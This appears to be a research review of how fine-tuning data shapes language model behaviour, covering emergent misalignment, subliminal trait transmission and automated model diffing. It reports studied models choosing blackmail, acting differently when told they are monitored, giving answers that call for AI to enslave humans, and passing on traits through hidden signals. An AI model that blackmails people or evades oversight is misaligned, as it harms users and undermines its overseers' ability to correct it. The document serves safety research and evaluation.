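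The student models did not simply copy their teachers. Students had more date confusion when their teachers had more, but always less than their teachers did. Their blackmail rates were higher than their teachers'. Subliminal learning can pass on traits through unrelated data when the teacher and student have the same starting weights, but these models had different ones, which counts against that explanation.

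### Why replacing answers worked and deleting them did not

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date, and treated them in four ways:

| The 734 date prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo-data answers | Present |
| Olmo-data answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
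| Deleted | Gemini answers | Present, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo-data answers | Absent, almost unchanged |

Changing the teacher for 7 per cent of the prompts was enough to introduce or remove the trait, while deleting those prompts made almost no difference. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts involving role-play.

Ren and Sutherland's equation suggests a likely explanation. Prompts that mention dates overlap strongly with the test prompts, so their answers largely determine what the model does on them. If those answers give the year as 2026, they correct any tendency towards date confusion that the model picks up elsewhere. Deleting the answers to date prompts removes this correction along with the bad examples. The remaining 9,266 Gemini answers may each push only weakly towards date confusion, but nothing opposes them. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly describe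 neighbouring behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap. They don't know whether this happens because their filter missed mild examples or because the model infers what kind of assistant would write the other answers.

If the new principle has the side effect of making the developer's model refuse more medical questions, deleting the medical prompts from the training data may not help. Keeping those prompts and restoring the answers written under the old constitution is more likely to work, because the model is then trained on examples of the behaviour it should retain.

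Blackmail was harder to confine to particular answers than date confusion was. Almost every set of Gemini answers the researchers added to the Olmo data increased it, including a set of refusals covering 89 of the 10,000 prompts. When they mixed the two sources at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, while a small share was enough to raise blackmail. The blackmail results were also noisier. Most of these comparisons used one run per condition, so differences between individual sets of answers may be partly due to chance. The main pattern is more convincing because it appeared with three alternatives to Gemini's answers. It does not show which feature of the answers transmits the traits, since using a different teacher changes the style, length and content of the answers at once.

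### Adding a constitution before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples can only show a model how to behave in the situations they cover. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that these examples often leave open which general principle the model should learn. It proposes first training the model on documents that explain the intended principles. In the midtraining study that the University of Oxford describes, researchers tried something similar on a model with 120 billion weights. They generated 394 million tokens of documents based on Anthropic's constitution and mixed them with ordinary pretraining data. They trained four versions of the model on the documents in different orders and with or without written-out reasoning. They also trained a replay-only control on just the ordinary data, so any difference between the control and the other versions could not come from additional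 training on that data.

After midtraining, the four constitutional models chose blackmail less often than the control, by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The gap was 18.7 points after fine-tuning and 17.5 points after a further round of fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning made every model blackmail more, including the control, so a before-and-after comparison of one constitutional model would have hidden part of the benefit.

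Other effects were temporary. Right after midtraining, the constitutional models' behavior depended less on whether they were told that someone was monitoring them. They also held up better under pressure from a user and when values conflicted. None of these advantages lasted through fine-tuning. A study that tested the models only once could therefore have found different side effects depending on whether it tested them before or after fine-tuning.

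The blackmail result persisted, but the three similar figures are weaker confirmation than independent results would be, because each later model started from the weights of the earlier one. All four constitutional versions were also compared with the same control, so a control that happened to blackmail unusually often would have made every version look better.

The replay-only control also can't show that the constitution's content reduced blackmail. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the constitutional documents, while the control was trained on no additional text by Claude. Gemini's behaviour depended strongly on who wrote its training answers, so some of the reduction could come from Claude's writing in general. A second control trained on Claude-written documents about neutral subjects would test this.

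The researchers found no loss of ability on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and say the method does not reduce capability. But their results also show that, right after midtraining, the versions trained with written-out reasoning more often chose to comply with a request when the alternative was ethically better, a change the four ability tests could not have detected.

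## Narrow training data with broad effects

In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several new ones, including control arms used to identify which part of the training data matters for the effect.

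### Three versions of a coding dataset

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests. The researchers also asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. An AI judge rated 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans or gave violent advice.

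They compared this model with others trained in nearly the same way:

| Arm | What the user asks for | Answer | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a programming task | Insecure code | 20 per cent |
| Secure | Help with a programming task | Secure code | No similar effect |
| Educational | Insecure code, for example for a lesson | The same insecure code | No similar effect |

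The secure arm rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. It can't show which feature of the insecure answers causes the effect, because those answers differ from the secure ones throughout. The educational arm uses the same insecure answers and changes only the requests, so learning to produce flawed code can't be enough to cause the effect. Giving someone flawed code is deceptive if they wanted working software, but not if they asked for an example of a flaw. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalises from the intent the answers imply.

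Changing the request also changes how much the model has to learn. A model asked for insecure code probably already gives such code a fairly high probability, so its training error and weight updates are smaller. This could explain some of the difference between the insecure and educational arms, rather than intent. A test would be to train the educational arm until its weights had moved as far as those of the insecure arm.

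The educational control arm can also show misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which open models trained on the educational data were significantly more misaligned than the original models, though less so than models trained on the insecure data. A developer should therefore compare the control arm with the original model too.

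Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure model with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but didn't volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions. The insecure model did volunteer them, though it still refused most explicit requests for harm. Testing only for refusals would have missed most of the change.

### How general the effect is

The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions partly because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of only 6 per cent on 48 questions that the original team had fixed in advance.

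Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison of insecure and secure code on GPT-4o and 12 open models, most with two seeds per arm. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had each model complete every sentence three times. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect as the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, which removes any damage from fine-tuning on code in general.

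GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed, and the remaining seven with neither. Larger models generally showed larger effects.

Counting only significant results makes the effect look rarer than it does in the scores. With the same seed, an effect of 1.34 points in the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did not count as significant, while an effect of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B did. Llama-3.1-70B had effects of 0.99 and 2.06 points with its two seeds, so it counted as inconsistent even though both effects were in the same direction. With two runs per arm, a nonsignificant result often means only that the evidence is weak.

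The choice of dataset matters even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. This is partly expected because some of the test sentences concern people's safety, which the medical data deals with directly. But other groups have found broad effects from bad financial advice, dangerous sports recommendations and faulty car maintenance tips. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a pretrained model that had never gone through safety training, so the effect isn't only a loss of that training.

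Most of these datasets were written by AI models, so something about machine-written text might cause the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* with chemistry answers that people wrote on a public question-and-answer site. They trained one model on the answers with the most votes and another on the answers to the same questions with the fewest. Both models became more misaligned, the second more than the first. This difference is evidence that bad content contributes to misalignment even when people write it.

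These results are strong evidence that training a model on harmful data about one subject can change its behaviour on many others, but much weaker evidence that insecure code reliably does this to any model.

### Stopping before the side effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model for about 40 updates and saved it every few updates. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last saved version that was not significantly worse than the matching secure model, then measured how much of the insecure coding skill it had already learned. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the skill by update 8 and became misaligned only afterwards.

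In five of these seven runs, the last safe version had at least 90 per cent of the skill. In the other two it had 75 and 87 per cent, and the average over all seven was 93 per cent. This suggests that the broad change comes partly from continuing to train the model after it has nearly mastered the task.

Betley and colleagues had seen a similar order of events but were more pessimistic. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on each dataset with five seeds. The models' coding behaviour diverged before update 40 and their alignment only after it. Because coding performance kept improving from then on, they doubted that simply stopping early would solve the problem. The two groups mainly disagree about how much skill a developer can accept losing.

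Early stopping also worked less well than the average suggests. On the medical data, misalignment appeared when models had learned about 39 per cent of the skill on average, and no run kept 90 per cent of the skill while avoiding misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment rose as the error on the training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a model that learned the data equally well with clearly less misalignment. When the test questions are close to the training data, there may be little time between learning the task and becoming misaligned.

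A version that passes the test may still have changed, and the same test was used both to decide when to stop training and to check that stopping had worked. Schreiber and Goldstein then tried prompts designed to bring out misalignment. The early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the secure model, but the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained insecure one.

### Sensitivity to format and length

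The form of the training examples can matter as much as their content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises. For example, instead of asking a question about donating blood, the user asks for a function that decides whether someone may donate, and the code in the answer applies the same false rule. They also rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, examples in code format produced about half as much misalignment as the same content in advice format.

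The usual test questions are conversational, so advice resembles them more closely than code does. To measure this resemblance, Li and colleagues ran the original model on the training prompts and on hundreds of test prompts. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and calculated each test prompt's distance from that average. After fine-tuning, test prompts nearer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose.

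This correlation makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer that gave the best result. The pattern is still useful because a developer can calculate the distances before training and choose test prompts both near the new data and far from it.

Misbehaviour learned in training may spread more readily between similar tasks than between similar subjects. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made 12 training sets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained on harmful medical tutoring was generally more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text. Testing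 such a model only on other medical questions could therefore miss its worst side effects.

Tests can miss an effect when their prompts look too different from the training data. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the misalignment rate in every insecure model, including some that had seemed unaffected. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related problem with a proposed remedy. While training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, researchers told it that it was a malicious assistant, so that it would associate the bad behaviour with that instruction. The resulting model did well on the standard questions but became misaligned again under several harmless instructions, while the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

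Differences in answer length can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, and they concluded that length explained most of the apparent rapid recovery.

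This result shows that a change in answer length can be mistaken for a change in values. The same mistake would be easy to make in the constitution example, where the new principle could lengthen the helper's answers. However, the result comes from one model, and it doesn't explain away emergent misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced.

### One shared mechanism or several

Soligo and colleagues gave evidence in 2025 that different kinds of bad data change the same part of a model. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones, which gives a direction in activation space. Models trained on different datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If this holds generally, a developer could check that part of the model after any fine-tuning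 run.

Li and colleagues found that the agreement depends on format. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, even the directions for the same medical content in two formats had a similarity of only 0.46.

They then tested whether a direction from one model would work in another by removing it from the activations. If h is a vector of activations and v a direction of length 1, the new vector is

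h − (h · v)v

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28 per cent, so that direction is not a general remedy.

Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, financial advice and sports recommendations. They examined 368 attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each head, they copied its output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far later activations moved in the direction of misalignment.

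Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such head would be about one in a thousand. This comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, though, because the three models share the same base and some heads may strongly influence almost any behaviour.

Replacing heads gives better evidence. Haseeb and Tahir restored the original outputs of each model's top five heads and measured misalignment again, then did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers:

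| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads contribute to the behaviour, especially in the financial and sports models, but they don't account for all of it, since misalignment remained in every case. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. This reproduced 59 to 119 per cent of those heads' usual effect on the model's preference between a good and a bad answer.

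The evidence for a shared circuit is compatible with Li and colleagues' objection, because all three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of advice, and advice datasets are the ones whose directions agree. A test on insecure code, or on the same advice written as code, would show whether the shared heads matter beyond advice datasets. Haseeb and Tahir also used one small model and only nine prompts for the replacement test.

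Researchers also disagree about how to describe the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a character the model could represent before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues object that a fine-tuned model becomes less harmful on prompts far from the insecure-code data, while a model told to act evil does not. This is evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but the fine-tuned model could still use some of the same internal features. Neither account yet provides a check that works for every dataset.

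### Traits in unrelated data

Someone reading the insecure code could find its flaws, but other training data can pass on a trait without any such clue. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) is a study of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. The team first reported the effect in 2025.

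In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and simple punctuation, then kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these lists without the owl instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

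Two controls make the attribution convincing. Students trained on numbers from a teacher given no instruction showed no comparable change, and those trained on numbers from teachers that preferred other animals didn't come to favour owls either. Each arm had five training runs.

Models pass on harmful traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used three GPT-4.1 models as teachers, one trained on the insecure code, one on the secure code and one on the educational code. Each teacher wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, before training a student on each teacher's lists. The insecure teacher's student gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, and the other two students did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When the teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rates were about 8 per cent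 and less than 1 per cent, even though a filter had removed wrong answers and signs of misalignment.

The filter complicates the mathematics comparison because it removed 56 per cent of the insecure teacher's solutions but only 12 per cent of the educational teacher's. The students may therefore have trained on somewhat different problems as well as on different teachers' writing. The difference in problems is unlikely to explain violent answers to everyday questions, but a stricter comparison would keep only problems that passed the filter for every teacher.

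A hidden reference to owls is an unlikely explanation for the number results. Cloud and colleagues put the same lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and its preference didn't change. A model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. But the lists differ statistically. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers recorded how often a teacher began its answer with each number, then replaced every number in its lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists still transmitted between 40 and 92 per cent of the trait in small models. A statistician could notice such a difference between two datasets without knowing how it would affect the student.

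### Why related starting weights matter

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with numbers, a trait generally passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, but an OpenAI developer has said that these two have the same starting weights. A theorem helps explain why the shared base model matters.

Let the teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces some loss L, such as a loss that falls as the model favours owls more. Its weights become θ₀ + εd, where ε is a small number and d is −∇L, the direction that reduces L fastest. Now take an unrelated input x and suppose that the model has a single output, f(x), with gradient g. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about

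ε(g · d)

The student then takes a step to reduce its squared error in imitating the teacher. It moves in the direction

s = 2ε(g · d)g

and so

s · d = 2ε(g · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. Unless g · d is zero, a small enough step also reduces L, and the student favours owls slightly more.

Suppose d = (1, 2), g = (3, −1) and ε = 0.01. Then g · d = 1 and s = (0.06, −0.02). The student's second weight moves opposite to the teacher's, but s · d = 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so the step as a whole still reduces the teacher's loss. Cloud and colleagues prove the result for many outputs and inputs, and for the error measure that language models use.

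If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student's error also includes every other difference between the two models' outputs. Those differences may be far larger than the effect of the teacher's new trait, and the product s · d need not be positive.

The theorem covers one small training step in which the student imitates the teacher's exact outputs, but real students take thousands of steps on sampled and filtered text. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the effect, which could be far too small to notice. It therefore explains how unrelated data can carry a trait, but it can't be used to predict which traits will pass on.

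### Replications of subliminal learning

Later studies confirmed the effect and found that its strength varies a great deal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the effect reproduces reliably in some open models and not at all in others. Chess moves also carried traits, though generally less strongly than numbers did. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new kinds of training task, and all eight transmitted an animal preference.

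Ordinary prose can also transmit a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to that animal. Two of five preferences passed to the student model strongly, two weakly and one not measurably. The researchers inspected flagged samples by hand but had no human validation of the paraphrases' fidelity, so subtle differences in meaning may remain.

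Hidden transmission of a trait may not require related starting weights when the training data is prose. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which natural language carried a trait between models with different architectures. If that result holds up, the different starting weights in Google DeepMind's experiment with teacher models are weaker evidence against hidden transmission than they seemed. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also mentions an argument that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA training. If so, it matters less for full training, but it is still relevant to the many constitution experiments that use LoRA.

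A teacher model can pass on traits without writing any of the training text. Askin and colleagues had students write their own answers to harmless prompts, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. The students became misaligned, more so than students trained on answers the teacher wrote. Changing the text while keeping the same teacher changed how misaligned the students became, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks were most affected.

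### What a data inspection can miss

The helper model in the constitution example is much like the teacher that loved owls, with the new principle as its instruction. If the helper and the chat model come from the same base, even the helper's answers about recipes could make the chat model admit ignorance more often. They could also pass on any other changes the principle causes in the helper, such as a general lack of confidence. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on data that carries one trait also shifts related traits.

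A developer who compared the two sets of recipe answers might find no difference in meaning and conclude that only the answers about ignorance mattered. The developer would still be right to attribute the effect to the constitution as a whole, but would be wrong about which answers caused it, and would have no reason to look for side effects in subjects where the data seemed unchanged.

Automatic methods may do better than reading. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents one that, in its tests, could identify and prevent hidden transmission without harming performance on the task. For a single pair of constitutions, the developer can also test for the effect directly by training two more models using only the prompts where the principle doesn't apply, one on the answers written under the old constitution and one on those written under the new. If these models differ by more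 than run-to-run variation, the seemingly unrelated answers are causing part of the effect.

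## Comparing what the two models do

After training both models, the developer in the constitution example has to find out how their behaviour differs. Developers usually do this by running the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers a property that its designers thought to test, so a developer who relies on benchmarks alone can easily miss an unexpected side effect.

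A benchmark can miss a change even within the subject it covers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's written-out reasoning. On a benchmark that measures how likely a model is to agree with statements typical of a narcissist, the two models' probabilities differed by only 0.04. But in longer answers, the original mixed blunt opinions with anecdotes and flattery, while the retrained model analysed the statements step by step.

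### An automated search for differences

Pope and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such differences without a list of properties to check. It uses three collections of prompts: statements expressing 135 personality traits and attitudes, questions about common misconceptions, and the opening words of sentences from Wikipedia. The program groups the questions and sentence openings by meaning, and treats each trait as its own group. Both models then respond to the same prompts with the same sampling settings.

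The program divides the prompts in each group into two sets. GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model to prompts in the first set and describes how the two models differ. A different language model then tests the description on answers to the second set. It receives one answer at a time, without the name of the model that wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the first model. This test filters out descriptions that fit only the answers GPT-5 read.

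The program summarises the ratings as an AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the second. If the first model's answers get 80 and 60 and the second's get 70 and 30, the first model's answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A description that doesn't distinguish the models gives an AUC of about 0.5.

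A statistical test converts each AUC into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this high if the description were useless. With 135 useless descriptions, a cut-off of 0.05 would still let about seven through. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p(i) ≤ (i/M) × 0.05

and accepts the first i descriptions. Suppose five descriptions have p-values of 0.002, 0.015, 0.035, 0.038 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is below its limit, so the procedure accepts the first four, even though the third is above its own limit. The aim is to keep the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted descriptions that are false, at or below 5 per cent.

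The program can easily miss small differences. With 135 descriptions and 80 ratings for each, the first description to pass needs an AUC of about 0.72, or about 0.60 with 400 ratings for each.

### Recovering planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested the program on differences they had planted. They instructed one of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants power. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each. The program had to recognise each persona from answers to prompts about the other 35.

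In every run, at least one accepted description matched the planted persona. This is a lenient standard, because a single match among up to 35 descriptions counted as success. The AI judge that decided what matched also disagreed with each of two human raters in about a fifth of cases, roughly as often as the raters disagreed with each other. The average is better evidence, with 65 per cent of the prompt groups leading to a matching description. The figure ranged from 88 per cent for a wish to influence the world to 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which Gemini rarely expressed even when instructed to.

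An instruction to play a character probably changes a model's answers more than one extra principle in a constitution does, so the developer should expect the program to miss more side effects than this test suggests.

### Side effects of three real changes

Pope and colleagues then applied the program to three pairs of models. The first was the Llama pair above, where the change is called reasoning distillation. In the second, they used a method called ROME to edit ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B. The third compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs of the program:

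| Change | Traits (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as intended. It also refused harmful requests more consistently, described itself as an AI without personal goals and favoured human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these attitudes from DeepSeek's model, which wrote the reasoning and had been trained heavily on human feedback. But almost any training on an assistant's answers might have had a similar effect on Llama. A control model trained on answers without written-out reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

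Knowledge editing had the strangest side effects. One of the ten edits placed a man's death in Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model then brought up Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts. It often described entertainers as political figures. Its answers also read more like a psychological questionnaire, and it justified harm or deception more readily. On the benchmark for the 135 traits, the probability of agreeing changed by only about 0.015 on average. The Albanian theme is good evidence that the particular edits caused part of the drift, since there is no reason to expect general damage to the weights to produce that theme.

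The unlearned model more often left sentences unfinished or completed them with false or vague statements, though the differences were small. A developer who tested only personality traits would have found no differences. Low sensitivity is unlikely to explain that result, because Pope and colleagues used 400 ratings per description for this pair and only 120 for the distilled pair.

A description is accepted if it helps a model tell the answers apart, so one with an accurate part and a false part can pass. The number of accepted descriptions depends on which model gives the ratings. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the usual rater, the average for knowledge editing fell from 29.3 to 14.0 per collection. But with all three raters tested, distillation had the most accepted descriptions and unlearning the fewest. Each change was tested on a single pair of models, so these figures don't reflect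 variation between training seeds.

### How often automated searches are wrong

Without a correction like Benjamini–Hochberg, an automated search can report mostly false patterns. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several methods that use a language model to find patterns in another model's behaviour. The methods' false-discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. A few striking examples can easily suggest a pattern that disappears with more data.

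Benjamini–Hochberg may lose its guarantee when the hypotheses depend on each other in complicated ways, as claims about politeness, length and hedging often do. Madras and colleagues therefore use a related procedure, eBH, which allows any kind of dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the claim that there is no pattern, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. An e-value of 100 means the dollar has become 100 dollars, which is unlikely if there is no pattern.

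Let K be the number of hypotheses the researcher plans for and α the highest acceptable false-discovery rate. The procedure accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

k × (kth largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

With K = 20 and α = 0.1, the kth e-value must be at least 200/k. If the largest e-values are 250, 120, 70 and 40, the limits are 200, 100, 67 and 50, so the procedure accepts three hypotheses.

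Adding eBH to the existing methods lowered their false-discovery rates to about the target of 0.1. For the same number of queries, true discoveries also fell by 36 per cent on average. Half of the queries now went to testing, and some true patterns didn't have enough evidence to pass.

Planning for too many hypotheses makes this loss worse. If the researcher in the example had set K to 40 but tested only 20, the limits would have doubled and no hypothesis would have passed. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it restricts the information from earlier results that the search program can use to choose the next test. DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods.

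Missed side effects are a more serious problem than false discoveries for the claim that only one property differs. A search that finds no differences has a false-discovery rate of zero, no matter how many side effects it missed.

### What makes a description useful

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, asked what a good description of a difference should look like. They proposed three criteria:

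- It should generalise, meaning that it predicts how the models answer new prompts.
- It should be interesting enough to matter to someone who uses or studies the models.
- It should be neither as narrow as "uses the | character more often" nor as broad as "gives better answers".

They measured generalisation with two numbers. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the described behaviour appears at all. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the description names the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into one score, equivalent to

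frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55 per cent of the time. A developer would want to know about the first if it concerned dangerous advice, but could probably ignore the second.

Kempf and colleagues used these measures to compare two methods on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences and has each group summarised. The more complex method passes all the answers through a third model and finds which of its internal features respond more often to answers from one of the two models being compared. Both methods gave descriptions of about equal accuracy and frequency. The simple method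 described broader behaviour ("uses tables to present organized and structured information"), while the other tended to pick out symbols.

One test used a Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the intended change, which was that the model gave harmful advice. The simple method's description of this change had 100 per cent accuracy but applied to only 3.4 per cent of the 500 new prompts, or about 17. An unintended difference in length was much more common. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

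Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria apply only to the differences a method reports. They provide no way to count the ones it misses.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the differences those prompts bring out. In another project from 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind let an AI model write its own prompts. This "diffing agent" starts with an everyday request, such as asking for the capital of Australia, and has up to ten turns to investigate two models. In each turn, it can send them prompts and get up to five answers from each. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical, look for a pattern, try to find prompts where the pattern fails, and report a difference only if it survives those attempts. They ran the agent 50 times per pair of models, each time with a different starting request.

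The agent found specific differences. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both sex and name. Gemini 2.5 Flash also misread some unformatted Python code because it treated a line break as a space. A fixed set of prompts might well include none that reveal this second difference.

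To measure false positives, the researchers gave the agent two identical models, so any difference it reported had to be false. They describe the rate as generally low, but even a rate of 5 per cent would produce two or three false reports in 50 runs. The agent also proposes and tests each pattern in the same conversation, so it may favour prompts that confirm the pattern. The researchers expect that using a separate agent for testing would reduce the errors substantially.

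They also planted differences that appeared only under certain conditions. For example, one model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. A hidden instruction can change a model's answers even when its condition isn't met, so a program added the instruction only to prompts that met the condition. There were seven conditions and three behaviours. The agent earned half a point for identifying the condition and half a point for identifying the behaviour. A version that was too narrow earned a quarter point.

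The agent often solved the problem fully or in part, and was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In a related test with subtler behaviours, one model changed its Python indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but reported it as a general habit. A developer reading that report would know about the side effect but be wrong about when it occurs.

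With the subtler behaviours, such as giving answers about 10 per cent longer than usual, an agent that could question both models almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model.

### The Gemma model and its unintended differences

The most important result for matched pairs was the agent's failure to find the difference that fine-tuning was meant to produce. Other researchers had fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. Google DeepMind's team gave the agent this model and the original. The agent reported several differences, but not the assumption about the user.

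The differences the team spot-checked seemed to be real. The fine-tuned model gave short answers in a single paragraph, where the original used headings and long explanations. In conversations about safety, it no longer mentioned that it was an AI. It gave only final answers to logic puzzles, and left code unformatted even when told to format it. The team infers that models trained to have one unusual trait generally also have "a bundle of other differences", some more noticeable than the trait itself.

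One model is weak evidence for a claim about such models in general, and the team says it looked into this only briefly. But Kempf and colleagues tested the same Gemma model with their two methods and got much the same result. Both methods found shorter answers and lower quality, but neither found the assumption. Their Qwen model also gave much shorter answers than its original. The agent therefore probably did not invent this combination of differences.

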